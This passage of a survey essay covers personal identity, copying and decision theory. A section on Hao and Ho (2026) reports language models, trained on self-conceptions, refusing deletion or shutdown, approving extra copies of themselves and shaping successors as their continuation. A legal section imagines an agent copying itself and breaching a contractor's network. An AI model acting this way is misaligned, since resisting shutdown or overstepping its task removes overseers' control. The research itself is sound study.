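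Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two women wake at the same time in separate rooms and bet from a joint account. If each treats her choice as evidence of the other's, they lose in the same way. He grants that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one, since two rational people who want different things can do worse than they might have, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But these women want exactly the same thing, so conflicting aims can't explain their loss.

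Someone who chooses a policy beforehand avoids the trap. Buying the second ticket in every white or black room has an expected value of ½ × (−24) + ½ × 18 = −3, so she rejects that policy. Like the evidential theorist, she assumes she will choose the same way in both colours of room, but she still counts the outcomes that make the ticket a bad buy.

It is less clear that these arguments show what Beauty should believe. Armstrong points out that they assume something about how the women value each other's money. Schwarz argues in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* that Beauty's exposure to such losses doesn't show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. The dispute about belief has also continued without appeal to bets. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty has dreams, during which her credence in heads is ½. Ackermans argues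 that principles Lewis's followers accept require this credence to fall when she then learns that someone has woken her today. Ackermans also rejects a new defence of Lewis's position that Schwarz published in 2025.

### When choosing from the inside agrees with the plan

A causal theorist can often follow the best plan without giving up her theory. As with the driver and his twin-self, if her choices depend on one another only because exact copies make them, a causal theorist with thirder beliefs will always be willing to carry out the best plan. But she may be equally willing to carry out a worse one. Suppose Red and Green share an aim and each presses a button. If both press right they achieve 2, if both press left they achieve 1, and otherwise they achieve nothing. Ada would have chosen right if she had chosen for both. But if Red and Green each expect the other to press left, neither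 can improve the outcome by pressing right alone.

Finding the best plan can be very hard, so *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also studies a less demanding standard, under which a player treats what she does elsewhere as unaffected by her present choice. The best plan always meets this standard, but other plans may too.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the question to agents who face a predictor instead of a copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Causal theorists usually take both, since their choice can't change the contents. But if the predictor works by simulating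 the agent, she may be the simulation, whose choice determines the contents. If she gives each possibility a credence of ½, taking only the opaque box is better in expectation by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

In one of their examples, the predictor is a twin. Dorothea has to decide whether to cooperate with her sister Theodora, who will face the same decision twice without remembering the first time. Dorothea thinks that Theodora's chance of cooperating each time depends on Dorothea's own chance, exactly as it would if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority five times in six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and give herself a one in seven chance of being real. Cooper and colleagues prove that some reasonable beliefs about one's location make causal theory compatible with the best plan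 whenever the dependence has a slope at every point. If the dependence jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about one's location make the two compatible.

All of these results assume that every copy is trying to increase the same payoff. Once the lights are on, Red knows where she is and no longer wants what Ada wanted, so the results can't reconcile the two.

### Anticipation and selfishness

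An updateless agent needs values that attach to whole histories of the world. Dai listed translating human preferences faithfully into this form as a major open problem, and he later traced much of the difficulty to the way people state their wishes in terms of what they anticipate. Suppose Ada wants not to be in pain tomorrow. One drug would leave Red with a pain of 3 and Green with none, while another would leave each of them with a pain of 2. If Ada means that she wants as little total pain as possible among her successors, she should choose the first drug. If she means that she wants none of them to suffer badly, she should choose the second. She has to decide which she means before Dai's procedure can find the best policy, and the procedure doesn't help her decide.

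Like expected utility theory, Dai's theory takes preferences as given. But much of the puzzle about copying was what Ada ought to care about, and the theory doesn't help her answer that.

Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. For example, each of the women in the dark expects to gain 1 if the deal stands and nothing if Red is free to cancel it. If they could alter their own motives then, each would choose, for purely selfish reasons, to care equally about both women. If they had woken with the lights on, Red would have had no such reason to change. It is odd that something as basic to her outlook as selfishness would depend on when the lights came on.

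His two kinds of selfishness correspond to physical and psychological accounts of identity, but he thinks it is better to start from an agent's preferences than from either account, and to use them to work out which later people it makes sense to call the same agent. On this approach, two people could divide in the same way and rightly disagree about whether they had survived. Parfit would presumably object that this leaves no way to criticise the preferences, because if a woman cared about whichever successor woke up nearest the door, that successor would count as her.

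The policy also depends on the point from which the agent chooses it. Ada chooses from last night, when she didn't know which woman she would be. If she imagined choosing before she knew whether she would be Ada or the receptionist, she might give the receptionist's interests as much weight as her own, and the policy would become a form of impartial morality. An updateless agent who wants to avoid this result needs a reason to go back no further than last night. Ada can say that her values began with her own life and that she has no earlier standpoint, but Red could give much the same reason for choosing from this morning.

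### Whether Red should keep to the policy

Defenders of updating can accept that agents with a fixed policy often end up better off, but deny that this makes their choices rational. Schwarz argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. Nearly everyone who would leave it finds the million, while most who would take it do not. On Schwarz's view, the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Anthony DiGiovanni made a related case in 2024 for evidential theorists who update on their own location, even when this leads them to accept bets they would have ruled out beforehand.

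By the same argument, it may have been good for Ada to have successors who keep her bargains, but that gives Red no reason to keep this one. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays $100 for the sake of a coin-toss result that didn't happen, and nobody receives the $10,000. In Ada's deal, Green is in the next room and will actually lose 3 if Red cancels, so Red has a moral reason to keep the deal, whichever theory of choice is right. But she would have the same reason if Green were a stranger, so that reason doesn't support the idea that all of Ada's successors should act as one.

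*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such choices are easier to accept as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. Red has Ada's savings and is carrying on her plans, and Ada made the deal assuming that her successors would honour it. That may be enough for Red to owe her some loyalty. But someone who thinks promises bind only the people who made them will first want to know whether Red is Ada, which is the question the policy was meant to avoid.

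### Opposed preferences in one chooser

Ada can choose a policy for Red and Green because both start from her preferences. But when she and Bea merge into Cora, Cora starts from two sets of preferences. Ada's best policy for Cora may be to preserve the wood and Bea's may be to build on it, and Cora can't follow both.

Armstrong's theory partly covers agents who are not identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices two agents might make, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads them to choose in a way that makes it true. "We will both choose alike" is self-confirming for two similar people in a prisoner's dilemma, since each will then see that cooperating is better for both. But people with different aims can disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete for such agents until they agree on a method,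 and he doesn't supply one.

Suppose preserving the whole wood is worth 5 to Ada and nothing to Bea, while building all over it is worth 3 to Bea and nothing to Ada. Building on one corner is worth 4 to Ada and 2 to Bea. If they can't agree, each will spend 1 unit tonight trying to bind Cora to her own preferred option, with an even chance of success. Failing to agree is therefore worth 1.5 to Ada and 0.5 to Bea, so both would be better off agreeing to build on the corner.

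The corner also has the highest total when the two women's figures are added, with 6 against 5 and 3. But if utilities only represent preferences, nothing fixes the size of Ada's unit relative to Bea's. Multiplying all of Ada's figures by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, yet preserving the wood would then beat the corner by 50 to 42.

John Nash's bargaining method avoids the problem by multiplying the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For the corner, the product is (4 − 1.5) × (2 − 0.5) = 3.75, and every other option leaves one woman worse off than she would be without an agreement. Changing the size of Ada's unit changes the product but not the ranking. However, the method favours whoever would lose less if they failed to agree, so Ada could improve her share by hiring a better lawyer.

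Cora still has to carry out the agreement. Suppose Bea's wish to build doesn't survive the merger, and Cora wakes up wanting to preserve the whole wood. When Red cancels the deal, she harms Green, who can complain, but no separate Bea remains to object if Cora leaves the corner alone. Cora's only reasons to build are loyalty to what Bea wanted and the fact that Bea might not have agreed to merge if she had expected Cora to break the agreement.

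Fusion can also remove a conflict created by fission. Suppose the gains and losses in Ada's original deal are sums of money, and the clinic will merge Red and Green again this evening, before either has spent anything. The merged woman will have both the loss of 1 and the gain of 3. Red can then keep the deal out of self-interest alone, because Green's money will soon belong to Red's own successor. If the deal instead gives Green a pleasant day and Red an unpleasant one, the merger comes too late to make up for Red's day, and she has the same reason to cancel as before.

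## Experiments on how people and language models treat copies and successors, from 2010

Philosophers have mostly argued about how Ada ought to judge and choose, while psychologists have studied how people actually judge cases like hers. Computer scientists have recently put similar questions to language models. These studies can show how agents with a given view of the self judge and choose, but not which view is true, since most people could be wrong about identity. They also bear on two claims that philosophers have made without much evidence: that everyone finds it absurd for one person to be in two places, and that giving up belief in a lasting self weakens the fear of death.

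### One person in two places

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested the first claim in six experiments with 656 people in the United States. In the first experiment, a hundred people read about Derek, who owns a machine that scans his body and rebuilds it elsewhere. Half read that he asks to visit his wife on Venus, where a man steps out and she hugs him. The others read that he asks to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and that a man steps out on each planet. In the second group, 70% chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. When asked where Derek was at the end, 56% of that group placed him on both planets, compared with 2% of the first group.

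In the second experiment's story, doctors put one half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and his wife and mother each greet one of the men who wake. Of the participants, 73% said that Derek hugged both women, but only 51% said that he was in both recovery rooms. Average agreement that both women were hugging the same man was 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

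Readers might have given these answers because the wife and mother treat each man as Derek, or because they didn't want either woman to lose him. So in the later experiments, Derek has left his shirt on Venus and his trousers on Mars, or, in one version, his infant daughter on Venus and his infant son on Mars. Between 70% and 80% of readers answered that he fetched both. It made no difference whether the two men stayed away for a second, an hour or a week, or whether one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

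But Weaver and Turri also added a reunion to all the later stories, in which the two men step back into the machine and a single man comes out on Earth holding both things. Parfit had imagined separating his brain's hemispheres during an exam, working on a problem in two ways at once, and then reuniting them. He thought we would call this one person partly because the mind was soon reunited. The first two experiments have no reunion, but their stories include the wife and mother. No experiment removes both influences, so the evidence is weaker for a permanent division like Ada's than for a temporary one. The two men also never come to want or believe different things.

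Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked 1,525 people about accidents that split a person into two continuers, each of whom kept different things from the original's life. Participants divided compensation money between the two or ruled on their claims to an inheritance, and judged which of them was the original. Most based their decisions mainly on memory, personality and other psychological features, but gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many judged that both continuers were the original.

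These answers don't refute the argument from transitivity, because people may use "the same person" more loosely than that argument requires, or may not notice that their answers conflict. Weaver and Turri mention similar results for an iceberg that splits in two and for animals that go through a duplicating machine, so people evidently don't make an exception for persons. Still, many of these participants accepted something close to the claim that two bodies at opposite ends of the earth are the same person, which Parfit thought "intolerable".

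An outsider who divides an inheritance is also in a different position from Ada, because he has to be fair to two claimants who already exist, while she has to decide how much of her own comfort to give up for each.

### Connectedness and patience

Ordinary saving is one way to measure that kind of concern, though it involves only one successor. Parfit held that someone may rationally care less about a future self to whom she is less connected. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) asked whether people do. They define connectedness as the proportion of a person's defining psychological features that she believes will persist.

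In the first study, researchers approached 141 students at an American university one or two weeks before graduation. All the students read that daily life changes a great deal after college. One group then read that a person's core identity changes most, and the other read that it changes least. Each student made eight choices between a $120 gift card next week and a card worth between $120 and $240 in a year. One participant would receive the card he or she had chosen in one of the eight decisions. According to Columbia Business School, students who expected a major change were much more likely to take the smaller, earlier card.

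Someone who expects to change might also doubt that she will still want a weekend trip next year. Bartels and Urminsky therefore ran a second study where uncertainty about the future or their own tastes shouldn't have affected people's choices, and those who felt disconnected were still more impatient. In their last study, they measured how connected people felt to their future selves without trying to change it. Three weeks later, those who had felt more connected were more willing to wait for a card worth more. An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found no such correlation, so the experiments that changed people's sense of connectedness are stronger evidence than the correlations.

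These results describe what people do, so an economist could accept all of them and still think the students should have waited. The studies involve only one successor, so we can't use them to predict whether Ada would double her concern or divide it. Low connectedness also differs from the passing-flame view, on which each state causes the next and nothing is carried over. A woman could accept that view and still expect next year's successor to share nearly all her traits.

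### The monastics who feared annihilation

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues asked people with very different religious backgrounds how similar their personality, tastes, values and goals would be in a week, a year and five years, and whether some essential core of the self stays the same throughout life. They also measured several fears about dying, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

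Another task tested generosity. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and held the only dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. A stranger with the same disease could have it instead. Participants decided who should get the dose in each of ten cases, in which the stranger would gain anything from a month or less to more than five years of life. The table shows average scores and the share of participants who kept the medicine in every case. The number of participants varied by task, and the lay Buddhists did not do the last one.

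| | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Non-religious Americans | as above | as above | 3.33 | 31% |

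The researchers had predicted the opposite. Thirty Tibetan monastic scholars had in effect done so too, since they thought a good Buddhist's fear of self-annihilation should be about 2.2. The monastics said the doctrine that there is no lasting self helped them, and 95% ticked it as a reason not to fear death. Their total score across all the fears was no higher than most other groups', so their fear of losing the self in particular set them apart. They believed in an afterlife as strongly as the other religious groups, so weaker belief in an afterlife doesn't explain the result.

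Taken at face value, the monastics' choices don't fit their stated view. Under Parfit's discount, someone so weakly connected to his later self would have hardly any selfish reason to keep the medicine. Under the more radical Buddhist position, the only basic reasons are to reduce suffering and promote happiness, so he should give it to a stranger who could live for five more years. Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that monastics might be more honest than other people, or might think they could do more good with the time. They say further studies would have to test such explanations.

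Their own explanation is that the monastics deny a lasting self but still feel like one. People who remember a first kiss or imagine next summer feel that they are the same person who had or will have the experience, whatever they believe about the self. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which takes long meditation to dislodge. If training has removed the monastics' belief in a self that passes to another life but not their sense of being one person in this life, death will look to them like the end of the only self they feel they have.

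None of the monastics was a long-term meditator, so the study doesn't show whether fully absorbing the passing-flame view changes a person's concern. But it is evidence against the claim that accepting the doctrine is enough to change it. That is more awkward for Parfit than for a Buddhist teacher, because Parfit offered his readers arguments but no programme of meditation.

It is also doubtful that the doctrine caused the fear. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese Buddhists mostly rejected a core self too, and feared annihilation about as much as Christians did. Monastics differ from lay people in many other ways, and the study was observational. Some monastics may also have been reciting doctrine. Every one of them rated their connectedness to themselves in five years at exactly zero, meaning "completely different" in personality, tastes and values. The lamp simile doesn't imply such a complete change,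 since each flame is usually much like the last.

The result also conflicts with research on smaller changes of belief. Woike and colleagues cite experiments in which people who expected to change gave more to charity. Perhaps expecting to change makes people care less about their future money without making them more willing to die.

### What a language model's "I" refers to

A language model produces text using a large set of numbers, called weights, that it acquired in training. When it produces the word "I", the word could refer to the weights, to one of the many processes that can run on them at once, each with its own conversation, to the series of versions that a developer releases, or to goals or preferences that different models can share. If a company deletes one version's weights and keeps its successor, this destroys the model if "I" means the weights, removes part of it if "I"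 means the whole series, and leaves it intact if "I" means a goal that the successor still pursues.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models whose weights are public to identify themselves with their weights, running process, lineage, goals or preferences. For each of these conceptions, they wrote 1,200 short exchanges about what the model is, what would count as the same individual and when it would end. They removed any statement of a preference, an intention or a value. Training each model separately on each conception gave 25 variants, which they compared with the original "base" models.

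Hao and Ho then described proposals to end one of the five things and asked whether the model approved. They report that every conception made models more likely to protect what they had learned to call themselves, but their model-by-model results support this only in part. On average, refusals to delete the weights rose from 53% in the base models to 71% in the variants that identified with their weights. The corresponding refusals rose from 29% to 62% for the running process and from 39% to 82% for the lineage. But refusals to replace the goal stayed at 69%, and refusals to replace the preferences fell from 97% to 91%. The pattern is clearer when the trained variants are compared with each other. Variants trained on each conception protected the thing they identified with more often than the other four kinds of variant did on average. Training also made models more willing to give up some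 things. Variants that identified with their lineage refused to delete the weights in only 5% of answers, compared with 53% for the base models.

Other scenarios resemble Ada's more closely. In one, a second deployment (a model set up for a particular job) runs independently elsewhere with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences as the first. The model had to say whether that deployment was itself. In the next, an operator proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work either to this identical deployment or to an unrelated one. In the last, the operator proposes making an extra copy that no task requires. The table gives averages over the five models.

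| Trained to identify with | Identical deployment "is me" | Approves identical replacement | Approves unrelated replacement | Approves extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Lineage | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goals | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

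The first column mostly tests whether the training worked, since the exchanges had defined the model as whatever has those weights or that goal. The figure for lineage is low because in many answers the model called both deployments parts of one self, which the researchers counted as "not me". The replacement figures are more informative. A model that identified with something that can exist in many places usually accepted its own shutdown if that thing would continue elsewhere. Parfit's traveller would do the same if he believed that Relation R was what mattered. Models that identified with the running process answered more like the dying man on the branch line, who finds little consolation in having a replica.

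The base models' average of 47% comes from widely differing approval rates of 0%, 16%, 36%, 83% and 100%. In the model with 83%, every conception in the table lowered approval of an identical replacement, and the rate in the model with 100% could not rise. But the gap between approval of an identical replacement and approval of an unrelated one grew in all five models under each of the four conceptions that allow many instances.

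The averages for extra copies also combine opposite results. One base model approved of extra copies 69% of the time, but after training it approved 12% of the time or less under each of those four conceptions. Approval rose in the other four models. Hao and Ho think this rise matters most for safety, because the training exchanges never suggested that more copies would be better. The definitions don't imply it either. Someone can be certain that both Red and Green are her and still see no gain in having two successors if she averages over them.

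In another scenario, the models had to configure a more capable successor from the same lineage. Base models nearly always made it a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator. Variants that identified with their lineage, goals or preferences trained the successor to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but their scenario includes no such instruction and leaves the choice to the model.

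These results are all answers to described scenarios with fixed options. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, so nobody knows whether they would act the same way if they could. The researchers trained each variant only once and used another language model to classify the answers. They also deliberately trained the models to hold these conceptions, so the results don't show what an ordinary model takes itself to be, if anything. The preference for continuing may have arisen because the training text said when the model would "end" and models learn from human writing, in which people usually try not to end.

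Doctrine about the self did not lead the monastics to make the expected choices, while 1,200 short exchanges changed the models' choices considerably. The comparison is loose, but the monastics already had memories and fears when they learned the doctrine, and these counteracted it. A language model may have little besides text to counteract a new definition of "I".

### Counting agents for liability

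Courts may have to decide such cases whatever a model calls itself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who asks an AI agent to improve her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out a swarm of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and no company will claim the agent that authorised the connection. It is unclear whether the original and its seventeen copies count as one culprit or eighteen.

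The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents that last long enough, and have coherent enough goals, for the law to influence them directly. A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals, so a court that can't tell agents apart may punish the wrong one.

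Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. An act would count as the corporation's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, and the agents in charge could give others limited permission to use that certificate. Because a disloyal agent could waste or steal the assets, managers would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Corporations whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving corporation to behave like a single agent with stable goals, even as the programs inside it copy, merge and disappear.

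This avoids the question of how Red and Green should share a debt of Ada's, which the mango thief example left open. An A-corp owes its debt once, however many copies are running it, and deleting the copy that did the harm doesn't cancel the debt. A court could collect the money without deciding which later program, if any, was identical to the wrongdoer.

The proposal works less well when the copies' goals diverge. A copy that no longer shares the corporation's aims loses nothing when the corporation pays, just as Red loses nothing if Green is fined. The proposal relies on managers to notice such copies and withdraw their permissions, but they may not do so before the harm occurs. An agent could also act without a certificate, in which case the corporation would not count as having acted and a court would again have to find out which agent did it.
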